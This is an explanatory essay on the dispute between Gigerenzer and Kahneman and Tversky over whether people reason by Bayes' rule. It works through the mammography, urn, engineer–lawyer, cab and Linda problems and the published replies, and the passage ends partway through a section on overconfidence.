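# Gigerenzer versus Kahneman on whether people reason by Bayes' rule, and whether they can learn to

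## What is Bayesian reasoning, and what is in dispute?

Bayesian reasoning is the revision of a belief in light of new evidence according to Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for how much the belief should change. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient is probably healthy should think illness more likely after a positive test. The doctor can use the rule to calculate how much more likely, given how common the disease is and how often the test is wrong.

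Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether people revise their beliefs like this, even roughly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky held that people instead rely on heuristics, simple rules that use only part of the available information and lead to predictable errors. Gerd Gigerenzer replied that much of the apparent error came from how experimenters worded their problems and marked the answers, and that people do much better when they are given the same information in another form.

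### The rule, and one case worked through

To apply the rule, take the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. This is the prior, or the base rate when it comes from how common something is in a population. Multiply it by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Then divide by the overall probability of the evidence, counting the cases where the hypothesis is true and the cases where it is false. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. With H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given":

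P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the formula a mathematical triviality because it follows almost directly from the definition of conditional probability. The formula is useful because it relates P(E | H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, to P(H | E), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The two look alike but can differ greatly. In the encyclopedia's example, about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were aged 75 or over, but only about 8% of Americans of that age died that year.

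Medical tests are the standard illustration of Bayesian reasoning. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and its false-positive rate is the share of healthy people who test positive. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) used a problem that has since become the field's stock example. One per cent of women aged forty who take part in routine screening have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman with cancer and 9.6% for a woman without it. The task is to find the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

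The true positives make up 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 of all the women screened, and the false positives make up 0.99 × 0.096, or about 0.095. The posterior is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.095), or 7.8%. Doctors call this the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with a positive test who have the disease. It is low because there are 99 healthy women for every ill one, so the roughly 10% of healthy women who test positive outnumber the 80% of ill women who do.

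The same sum is easier in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and in this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive test it equals the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.80 ÷ 0.096, or about 8.3. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 8.3 to 99, or roughly 1 to 12. This is again a probability of about 7.8%.

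Odds also separate the strength of the evidence from the starting point. The same mammogram result, with the same ratio of 8.3, would give a woman about an 81% chance of cancer if a third of the women in her group had it. *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) examines how physicians use a mammogram to decide on a biopsy for a woman with a breast mass. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who adapted their problem from it, report that 95 of Eddy's 100 physicians put the posterior between 70% and 80%. Those answers would be correct if between a fifth and a third of the women had cancer to begin with, but the base rate in the problem was 1%.

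### Why the rule counts as a norm

Many philosophers and economists hold that people ought to obey Bayes' rule because incoherent beliefs cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its denial. This person will pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers have extended this argument from beliefs held at one moment to changes of belief. A separate argument appeals to accuracy. As *The Bayesian boom* explains, updating by Bayes' rule gives the best expected score under any scoring system that rewards forecasters for reporting what they really believe.

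Neither argument determines the prior. Two people can both follow the rule and reach very different conclusions because they started from different base rates. Several disputes over particular experiments depend on which base rate a sensible person should have started from.

### What "the mind is Bayesian" can mean

The claim that people reason by Bayes' rule can mean three things. The most literal is that people hold something like the three numbers of the mammography problem in their heads and combine them using the formula. A weaker claim is that their judgements match the formula's results, however they reach them. Some writers mean only that people ought to follow the rule, which could be true even if nobody ever did.

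Early researchers mostly made the as-if claim. In a history of the field, McKenzie points out that when psychologists of the 1960s found people good at estimating the spread of a set of numbers, they claimed only that people's answers matched the output of the formula for variance, not that anyone was averaging squared deviations. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* defends the same loose sense for Bayesian reasoning, arguing that people had to revise their expectations about food and danger long before anyone wrote the theorem down.

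People can satisfy Bayes' rule in the as-if sense without using it, so a right answer is weak evidence of how they reached it. For example, someone who ignores base rates will still pick the more probable of two hypotheses whenever the two are equally common. In *Bayesian probability estimates are not necessary to make choices satisfying Bayes’ rule*, Domurat, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2015) gave people computer tasks in which they learned probabilities from a set of pictures and then made a choice. They argue that simpler methods, some of them plainly fallacious, can reasonably often lead to the choice Bayes' rule requires. The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) endorses Colombo and Seriès's 2012 argument that experiments on perception show that Bayesian models predict behaviour well, but do not establish that the brain carries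 out Bayesian computations. Judging by the quotations in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), the literature still mixes the two claims. Some of the quotations treat Bayesian uncertainty as something the brain computes with, and others treat it as a framework for building theories.

Kahneman and Tversky rejected the first two senses and kept the third. They held that people do not reason by the rule, that their answers depart from it, and that the departures are errors. Gigerenzer also accepts the rule, which he describes in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* as a strict consequence of the axioms of probability. In that paper he says there is a good case for calling people irrational if the conditions for the rule hold, their forecasts depart from it systematically, and they do not learn from their errors. Kahneman and Tversky's experiments seldom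 gave anyone the chance to learn, so by this test a wrong answer to a problem on paper is weak evidence of irrationality. He also doubts that the conditions for the rule usually hold. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory.

### Untrained people, trained people and populations

Most of the famous experiments tested untrained people, who read a short problem and wrote down a number. People who did poorly could still do well after a course in statistics, or when the problem is restated as counts of women (the "natural frequencies" that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recommend). Separate evidence is needed to show whether people can learn to reason by the rule and whether the skill lasts.

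Whether errors are random or systematic matters when many people judge the same thing. Suppose half of a group of doctors put the woman's risk of cancer at 1% and the other half put it at 15%. Every doctor is wrong, but the average, 8%, is almost exactly right. If nearly all of them say 75%, the average is as wrong as the individual answers. Noise, or error that scatters around the truth, tends to cancel in an average, but bias, or systematic error, remains however many people are asked. The difference matters to economists because many of their models assume rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts contain no error predictable from information they had. The errors Kahneman and Tversky reported were predictable, so if people also make them in markets and elections, averaging will not remove them.

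### How the two sides came about

Enlightenment mathematicians such as Condorcet, Poisson and Laplace largely agreed that probability theory described how educated people already thought. In 1814 Laplace called it "nothing more than good sense reduced to a calculus". But the French Revolution had somewhat shaken his confidence. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage note that he repeatedly warned that the theory could not fully account for human judgement, because passion and desire could interfere with it.

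Experimental tests came much later, in the 1960s, when Ward Edwards and his group at the University of Michigan gave people evidence piece by piece and compared their changing estimates with those Bayes' rule would give. Edwards concluded that people revised their estimates in the right direction but too little, a pattern he called conservatism. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed the wider literature, covering 110 articles and more than 160 experiments, in "Man as an Intuitive Statistician", a phrase borrowed from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. They wrote that "man gambles well" and concluded that probability theory and statistics could serve as the basis for psychological models of inference (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021, *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*).

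Opinion changed within a few years. Tversky had run learning experiments with Edwards as a doctoral student, but in 1972 he and Kahneman wrote that the human judge "is not Bayesian at all". A year later they added that people making predictions "do not appear to follow the calculus of chance" and rely on a few heuristics, which sometimes give reasonable judgements and sometimes severe, systematic errors. Their best-known finding was base-rate neglect, the tendency to give the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires, or none. Their 1974 summary in *Science* launched what became the heuristics-and-biases programme, and its influence soon far exceeded that of the older work. Lejarraga and Hertwig found that by August 2020 the 1974 article had 15,159 citations and Peterson and Beach's review had 497.

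Philosophers and psychologists objected from about 1980, and Gigerenzer became the most persistent critic. He first published against the programme in 1987 and 1988, but *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) dates his entry into the debate to a fellowship at Stanford in 1989–90 and a talk he gave to Tversky's department in February 1990 on how to make cognitive illusions disappear. Kahneman then invited him to Berkeley, where the two debated in public. Much of this detail rests on Gigerenzer's own account, and he describes himself as a contestant in these events, not an observer. During the 1990s his research group developed a rival standard, ecological rationality, by which a rule of judgement is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it.

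The most direct exchange came in 1996, when Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accused Gigerenzer of attacking a position they had never held. By then they summarized the evidence much more mildly than they had in 1972, saying that people generally underweight explicitly stated base rates but do not ignore them. Tversky died on 2 June 1996. Kahneman shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and died on 27 March 2024, aged 90 (Princeton University, *Daniel Kahneman, pioneering behavioral psychologist, Nobel laureate and 'giant in the field,'* 2024).

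The parties never agreed on how to describe their dispute. The three philosophers who named it the "rationality wars" in 2002 thought the sides differed largely in degree, with one stressing people's errors in reasoning and the other their successes. Gigerenzer says they missed the point, because the dispute is over what counts as good reasoning. Kahneman and Tversky had said much the same about people's confidence in single judgements: "Our disagreement here is normative, not descriptive." The two sides also disagreed about the facts on base rates. Gigerenzer had written that people stop neglecting base rates when they draw the samples themselves, and Kahneman and Tversky answered with experiments in which people still neglected them.

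## What did Kahneman and Tversky find?

Kahneman and Tversky found that people often judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type, and give little weight to how common the type is. Their results displaced Ward Edwards's view that people are roughly Bayesian but too cautious.

### Edwards and conservatism

Most of the early experiments used urns or bags of poker chips. In *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (2019), a review for economists, Benjamin repeats a hypothetical example that Edwards gave in 1968. One urn holds millions of chips, 70% red and 30% blue. A second urn has the reverse proportions. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red urn?

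A red chip is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as probable if the urn is the mostly red one, and a blue chip is less probable by the same factor. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips give a likelihood ratio of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 30. Since the two urns were equally probable at the start, the posterior odds are also about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Edwards reported that most people say 70% or 80%, or odds of between 2 and 4 to 1.

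This shortfall is an example of conservatism. In his 1968 paper *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards wrote that people's revisions were orderly and usually proportional to the Bayesian ones, but that they needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as Bayes' rule would after one. He argued that the main cause was what he called misaggregation, in which people understand what a single chip means but cannot properly combine its meaning with that of the others. He later designed computer programs to do the combining for them.

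Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the shortfall was smaller when each piece of evidence was less informative. Economists returned to this finding half a century later.

### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky doubted that people were doing even a weak version of the Bayesian calculation. In their 1972 paper *Subjective probability*, they declared man "not Bayesian at all". They proposed that people judge the probability of a sample by its representativeness, meaning how similar it is to the population it might have come from and how well it reflects the process that produced it.

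They tested the idea on a close relative of Edwards's problem. Two-thirds of the cards in deck A carry one mark and a third carry another, and in deck B the shares are reversed. Different groups saw samples of different sizes, always with two-thirds of the cards carrying deck A's commoner mark, and estimated the probability that the sample came from deck A. Benjamin gives the results:

| Cards with each mark | Bayes' rule | Median answer |
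|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% |

All three samples resemble deck A equally well, and people were equally confident in all three cases. This is hard to reconcile with Edwards's explanation, because even someone who combines evidence badly should be surer after sixty cards than after six.

The result is unusually clear-cut, however, and Benjamin suspects that the typical subject reported the share of cards in the sample as the probability. The median answer stayed at 70% even when Kahneman and Tversky used more lopsided decks, in which five-sixths of the cards were of one kind. Later experiments found some sensitivity to sample size. Benjamin pooled the published data and found that the sample's proportions had about 85% of the influence they should have had, and its size about 41%.

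Judging by representativeness should also lead people to neglect base rates. A shy and tidy person resembles a librarian just as much when librarians are rare, so anyone who judges by resemblance alone will ignore how rare they are. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested this in *On the Psychology of Prediction* with a sketch of a graduate student they called Tom W. The sketch described him as intelligent but not creative, fond of order and corny puns, and with little feeling for other people.

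One group of 69 people estimated what share of American first-year graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group, of 65, ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A third group, of 114 psychology graduate students, were told that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in his last year at school, using projective tests (in which people interpret ambiguous material). They ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them now.

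The likelihood rankings were almost identical to the similarity rankings, with a correlation of 0.97, but had a correlation of −0.65 with the estimated base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although the first group had estimated that humanities and education was about three times as large.

A sufficiently informative sketch could justify that ranking, since a likelihood ratio above 3 would outweigh the difference in size between the fields. But the psychology students had little confidence in projective tests. Their median estimate was that predictions of a person's field based on such tests would be right 23% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that the students should have stayed closer to the base rates. The inference is plausible but indirect, because nobody asked the students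 how much more likely the sketch was for a student in one field than in another.

In a follow-up study that tested the point more directly, Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups of participants sketches of five schoolboys. They told one group that people similar to the participants picked the right field from such sketches in about 55% of cases, and told the other group 27%. The second group had less reason to trust the sketches, so it should have relied more on the base rates. It was less confident, giving its first choices an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.70 in the first group, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. The groups' average correlations between rankings and base rates were 0.16 and 0.13, a difference well within chance.

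The same people then ranked the fields for a student called Don, about whom they knew nothing, and this time the correlation with the base rates was 0.74. They knew which fields were large, but stopped using that knowledge once they had a description. *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, a review of such studies, similarly distinguishes judgements of probability from judgements of confidence. Base rates and the reliability of evidence affect how sure people feel, even when they don't affect the probabilities as they should.

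### Engineers and lawyers

The Tom W. study relied on people's own guesses about base rates. In the best-known experiment of the 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates. They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that the five descriptions they were about to read had been picked at random. Another 86 people read the same five descriptions but were told that the full set covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups estimated the probability that each man was an engineer, and could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimates.

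One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 with no interest in politics and a liking for carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Nobody can say exactly how much likelier this is of an engineer than of a lawyer, but the design makes the question unnecessary. Whatever the likelihood ratio is, it is the same for both groups, so it drops out when one group's odds are divided by the other's:

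(70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) = 5.44

By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the group told there were more engineers. If the group told there were fewer puts the probability at 50%, the other should put it at about 84%. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. The difference was statistically significant, so people had not ignored the base rate completely.

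Without a description, people answered correctly, giving 30% in one group and 70% in the other. Kahneman and Tversky also described a man named Dick as 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which gave no evidence about his profession. The base rate was the only useful information, yet the median answer was 50% in both groups.

Other researchers have replicated the result for Jack many times, though their participants usually used the base rate more than those in the original study. The result for Dick is much less secure. In some of the later experiments that Benjamin reviews, people neglected the base rate when the description was uninformative, while in others they relied on it, as they should.

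Kahneman and Tversky found something similar when people predicted numbers. In this case the average serves as the base rate, and a prediction from unreliable evidence should stay close to it. They asked students to predict grades from scores on a "mental concentration" test and explained that a person could score quite differently after a bad night's sleep. These students' predictions were about as spread out as those of students who were given percentile grades and only had to convert them to another scale. Israeli army officers did the same when they forecast candidates' marks in officer training. They knew that such forecasts were only moderately accurate, but they spread them as widely as the actual marks, except that they predicted too few failures.

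### The cab problem

In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky devised the cab problem, which involves no personality to compare with a stereotype. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time under such conditions. What is the probability that the cab was Green?

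The witness is four times as likely to say "Green" when the cab is Green as when it is Blue. Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by four gives 60 to 85, or a 41% chance that the cab was Green. So the cab was probably Blue, even though the witness said "Green". According to Benjamin, when the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates in 1980, the most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy. 36% of them gave that answer, and only about 10% came close to the correct one. People have made the same mistake even when 99% of the cabs were Blue.

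Kahneman and Tversky found that the wording of the base rate strongly affected whether people neglected it. Far fewer did so in a version published in 1980, which said that Blue cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents. This gives a reason to suspect a Blue cab, because it suggests that Blue cabs are driven more dangerously. Bar-Hillel changed the evidence instead. Her witness had not seen the cab but remembered hearing an intercom, which was fitted in 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones. Most of the neglect disappeared, although the arithmetic was the same.

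Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and drop what seems less relevant. This explains these results, which resemblance alone does not. A witness who saw this particular cab seems more relevant than a figure about all the cabs in the city, so people drop the base rate. They don't drop it when given a figure about intercoms, because that figure is just as general. Her explanation also covers Jack and Tom W., since a description of one man is more specific than a count of people in his profession.

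The experiments support a narrower conclusion than "people ignore base rates", and Kahneman and Tversky stated some of the limits themselves. They expected base rates to matter more when the rates were extreme, or when the outcome meant passing a cut-off on a scale, such as winning a fellowship. They also pointed out that their subjects made few judgements and never learned the outcomes, unlike people in most earlier studies of prediction. Their main claim was that someone who knows which type a description resembles, and how common that type is, can predict the direction of the errors.

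### Two errors in one equation

Edwards's subjects moved too little on the evidence, and the people who answered 80% in the cab problem moved too far. The two findings look contradictory, but they fit together once the weight a person gives to the evidence is separated from the weight given to the base rate. The economist David Grether did this in 1980 by taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes' rule and adding two weights:

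log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

A person follows Bayes' rule when c, the weight on the evidence, and d, the weight on the base rate, both equal 1. A person can underweight the evidence (c below 1), the base rate (d below 1), or both.

Each classic experiment mainly measures one of the weights. Edwards's urns were equally probable, so the log prior odds were zero and d made no difference. Answers of 70% to 80% where the rule gives 97% imply that c was between about 0.25 and 0.4. In the engineer–lawyer study, both groups saw the same evidence, so the gap between their answers depends on d. The ratio of the two groups' odds was 1.2 where the rule requires 5.44, which puts d at roughly 0.1. Someone who answers 80% in the cab problem behaves as if c were 1 and d were 0.

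The equation also implies that if d is low enough, evidence for a hypothesis can make a person less confident of it, because the person discounts the prior when taking in the evidence. Benjamin finds this in data that Dale Griffin and Tversky published in 1992. Their subjects started with a 90% probability for one hypothesis and then saw a sample of ten that favoured it six to four. The probability should have risen to 95%, but the median answer was 70%.

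Grether's own experiment does not yield simple values for c and d, because his subjects only guessed which of two sources a sample of six had come from. He found that they favoured a source more when the sample matched its proportions exactly, as representativeness predicts. The results of his later experiments were much less clear, and Benjamin finds little sign of the effect in the pooled data.

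Benjamin's own estimates come from a meta-analysis of urn-type experiments and from averages of published figures:

| Experiments | Weight on evidence (c) | Weight on base rate (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample shown at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The same, only those that paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Evidence shown in stages | 0.53 | 0.88 |

All the weights are below 1, so participants in the urn experiments underweighted both the evidence and the base rate. Participants who were paid for accuracy gave more weight to the evidence than unpaid participants did, but less to the base rate. Individuals also differed widely from the averages. In several experiments, a third to a half of the participants did not change their estimate at all when they received a new piece of evidence.

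Benjamin uses c and d as descriptions of answers to particular problems, not as fixed traits of the mind, and the mammography problem shows why. With the weights in the first row of the table, a person would put the chance of cancer after a positive test at about 9%, close to the correct 7.8%, because the two errors nearly cancel. The weights in the second row give about 24%. Most of Eddy's physicians said 70% to 80%, far above both figures, so they were not reasoning as people do in urn problems.

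### Weak and strong evidence

How much weight people give evidence also depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that earlier experiments with a single draw from mirror-image urns had never used urns more evenly mixed than 60 to 40. They showed 500 people one card from one of two equally likely decks and varied the decks from almost evenly mixed to about 95% one suit.

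People overreacted to the weakest evidence, where c was above 2, and underreacted to the strongest, where it was about two-thirds. They were about right, on average, when 64% of a deck was of one suit. When a card justified a belief of 51%, they behaved as if it justified 52% or more, and when it justified 95%, they behaved as if it justified less. Conservatism is real, but it looked universal partly because experimenters had almost always used strong evidence.

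Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can usually tell which conclusion the evidence supports but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat it as moderately strong. In support of this, the effect was larger among people who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking, and it weakened with practice. It also appeared outside card problems, in an experiment where 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the last quarter.

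Their second card experiment varied the base rate as well. There were two, three or four decks, so the first deck had a prior probability of a half, a third or a quarter. Overall, participants gave this base rate 0.98 of its proper weight, and they neglected it significantly only when the evidence was strong. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects had read the base rate as a figure in a paragraph, whereas participants in this experiment could count the decks.

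## What does Gigerenzer object to, and what was the reply?

Gigerenzer objected to Kahneman and Tversky calling people's answers errors and explaining them by heuristics, though he did not dispute the answers themselves. He argued that many of the supposed errors went away when experimenters put the question differently. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) makes this case at length. Kahneman and Tversky answered in *Psychological Review* in 1996. Gigerenzer replied in the same issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), and both sides added postscripts.

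### Can a judgement about a single event be wrong?

In most of the famous problems, people judge something about one person or one event, such as whether Jack is an engineer. Frequentists define probability as the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way, so for them a single case has no probability. The mathematician Richard von Mises wrote that the probability of death, when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". Gigerenzer pointed out that frequentists have dominated statistics since about 1840. If von Mises was right, the laws of probability don't apply to Jack's case, so people who ignore the base rate when they judge him haven't broken any of them.

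Subjectivists, who treat probability as a degree of confidence, do assign probabilities to single events. Gigerenzer quoted one of them, Bruno de Finetti, who held that no experience can prove such an estimate right or wrong. But de Finetti also required a person's estimates to be consistent with one another, and Gigerenzer conceded that some of the disputed answers are inconsistent and so violate Bayesian theory. His objection also makes it harder to defend people as Bayesians, because if Bayes' rule does not apply to the question about Jack, then people who answer it well are not following the rule either.

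Kahneman and Tversky replied that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article concerned the probabilities of single events. Gigerenzer counted again and found thirteen biases, five of them with some single-event example. On either count, his objection does not apply to most of the biases. They also accused him of "normative agnosticism" and argued that some judgements about single events are plainly unreasonable. Most people agree, for example, that it is wrong to judge someone more likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer answered that a sensible person might make this judgement about a dying patient, taking the question to mean next week or the rest of the year. This shows that people reinterpret odd questions, but death within a week still cannot be more likely than death within a year, because the year includes the week.

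The philosopher Peter Vranas (2000) clarified Gigerenzer's position in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer told him that he was not claiming frequentism was true. Vranas understood him to mean that Kahneman and Tversky had to justify their norms, rather than assume them, because so many statisticians accept frequentism. Vranas rejected even this weaker claim. He argued that people are more or less confident about single events, and that their degrees of confidence can obey the mathematics of probability whether or not a frequentist calls them probabilities. An experimenter could satisfy the frequentist by asking "How confident are you?" instead of "How probable is it?"

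Vranas also offered the justification that Gigerenzer had asked for. He cited the argument that incoherent beliefs expose a person to sure losses, and a 1998 theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce assumed some reasonable conditions on how to measure the accuracy of beliefs and showed that, for any set of degrees of confidence that breaks the axioms of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate however the world turns out.

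Gigerenzer (2001) replied in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* with the story of a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters, but the psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients have a problem. A statement about a single event leaves out the reference class, the group of cases that the percentage refers to, so listeners fill it in for themselves. Gigerenzer gave a similar explanation for the results of a study in which forensic experts judged whether violent patients would offend again. Experts who gave probabilities said about 30%, while those who estimated how many of 100 similar people would offend again said about 20.

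Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, granted that the patients had misunderstood. But if the psychiatrist says "I am 30–50% confident that you will develop a sexual problem", that claim about one patient is clear enough once the patient knows what counts as a problem. Vranas also pointed out that Gigerenzer had not addressed his three arguments for the norms. Vranas has the better case here. Gigerenzer's story is a good reason for doctors to state risks as counts of patients, but it does not justify holding degrees of confidence that contradict each other.

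### Which base rate?

Vranas agrees with Gigerenzer that people can misapply a sound rule. The rule against murder may hold everywhere, but a court still has to find out whether a killing was an accident. Anyone who applies Bayes' rule likewise has to find out which base rate is relevant.

Kahneman and Tversky's answer to the cab problem, a 41% chance that the cab was Green, uses the share of the city's cabs that are Blue, 85%, as the base rate. In 1983 the decision theorist Isaac Levi objected that using this base rate would be the fallacy. The relevant figure is the share of Blue cabs among cabs that have accidents, and the problem gives only their share of the cabs in the city. This may partly explain why people used the base rate much more when the problem stated it as a share of accidents.

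The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had gone further in 1981. He proposed that the intuitions of untrained people are the final test of what is rational, which would make it very hard for any experiment to show that people in general are irrational. Gigerenzer agreed with some of Cohen's criticisms but rejected his assumption that everyone reasons rationally.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found another gap in the problem. In one version, the court tests the witness on equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, but most cabs on the street are Blue. A witness who knows this and wants to avoid mistakes will say "Green" only when he is fairly sure. Suppose that on the street he says "Green" for 40% of Green cabs and 3% of Blue ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 13 instead of 4, and the chance that the cab was Green is about 70%. Gigerenzer says correct answers can range from 20% to 80%, depending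 on what the witness knew and how he decided.

Vranas replied that missing information does not give a problem several right answers. He added that Tversky and Kahneman had supplied some of the missing information in a later version, in which the court tests the witness under the conditions of that night. Even so, 41% is correct only under assumptions that the reader has to supply.

These subtleties are less convincing as an explanation of what people actually answered. The most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, even when 99% of the cabs were Blue. If 99% is the relevant base rate, 80% would be correct only if the witness were about 400 times as likely to say "Green" when the cab was Green as when it was Blue. Anyone who defends the answer therefore has to disregard the 99% figure altogether, as Levi does.

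### Linda

Gigerenzer's second line of attack was to change the question and see whether people still made the error. His best-known example uses a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. It tests a simpler principle than Bayes' rule, namely that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone.

Tversky and Kahneman told 142 people about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people (85%) chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and explained it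 by representativeness, because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

Gigerenzer set their results beside those of the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, who in 1988 also asked about numbers of women like Linda:

| Question | Answers that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
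| Which would you bet on? | 56% |
| Rank the options by probability (Fiedler, two experiments) | 91% and 83% |
| How many women like Linda are in each group? (Fiedler, two experiments) | 22% and 17% |

Gigerenzer argued that representativeness could not explain the drop in the last row. The description resembles a feminist just as closely when it fits 100 women as when it fits one, so people who judge by resemblance should make the same mistake in both cases.

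Kahneman and Tversky answered that they had discovered the effect themselves. In the 1983 article they had described a health survey of 100 men and asked about two groups, those who had had a heart attack and those who were over 55 and had had one. Of the people asked for percentages, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, compared with 25% of those asked how many of the 100 men were in each group. Reversing the order of the questions cut the 25% to 11%. They were testing the idea that counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Gigerenzer replied that he had always credited them with the finding, and that they had not mentioned it in about four pages of discussion.

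They also ran a new experiment in which some people could not compare the two options. They asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description and to estimate how many were in various occupations. Among the 36 students who estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. Two other groups each estimated the number of teachers and only one of these options. The estimates for feminist bank tellers were significantly higher than those for bank tellers, so the error returned even though every question was about frequencies.

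An older result followed the same pattern. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text ended in "-ing". At another point in the questionnaire, they estimated how many had "n" as the second-to-last letter. The median estimate for "-ing" words was nearly three times as high, although every word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter.

Gigerenzer answered that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves, since nobody had judged both options. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a trial cannot show one drug to be more effective than another because no patient took both. Collins, who assesses the exchange point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, rightly sides with them here. The groups were too small to measure the effect precisely, but representativeness predicted its direction, and Kahneman and Tversky noted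 that Gigerenzer had no other explanation for it.

Gigerenzer also explained the original answers by arguing that people had understood the question differently. "Probable" can mean plausible or supported by evidence, and "and" can mean several things. In studies he cited, 20–50% of people seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was not a feminist, and another 10–20% seemed to read the longer option as "if she is a bank teller, she is a feminist". He also noted that most children can tell by the age of eight that a box of mostly brown wooden beads holds more wooden beads than brown ones.

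Misreading explains many of the errors, but probably not all of them. Tversky and Kahneman had ruled out the most common misreading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", which reduced errors from 82% to 57%. When the question was about bets, which avoids the word "probable", 56% still made the error. The 85% figure therefore overstates how many people reason badly about Linda, but resemblance does mislead people, and they resist it mainly when they can see both groups at once.

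### Confidence in one answer and in fifty

Gigerenzer's other example was overconfidence. Researchers ask people which of two cities is larger, say Hyderabad or Islamabad, and how sure they are of their answer. Typically, when people say they are certain, about 80% of their answers are correct, and when they say they are 90% sure, about 75% are correct.

With Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting, Gigerenzer added one question after every fifty, asking how many of the fifty people thought they had got right:

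| | Average confidence in single answers | Share they thought they got right | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people | 67% | 52% | 53% |
| 97 people | 72% | 52% | 56% |

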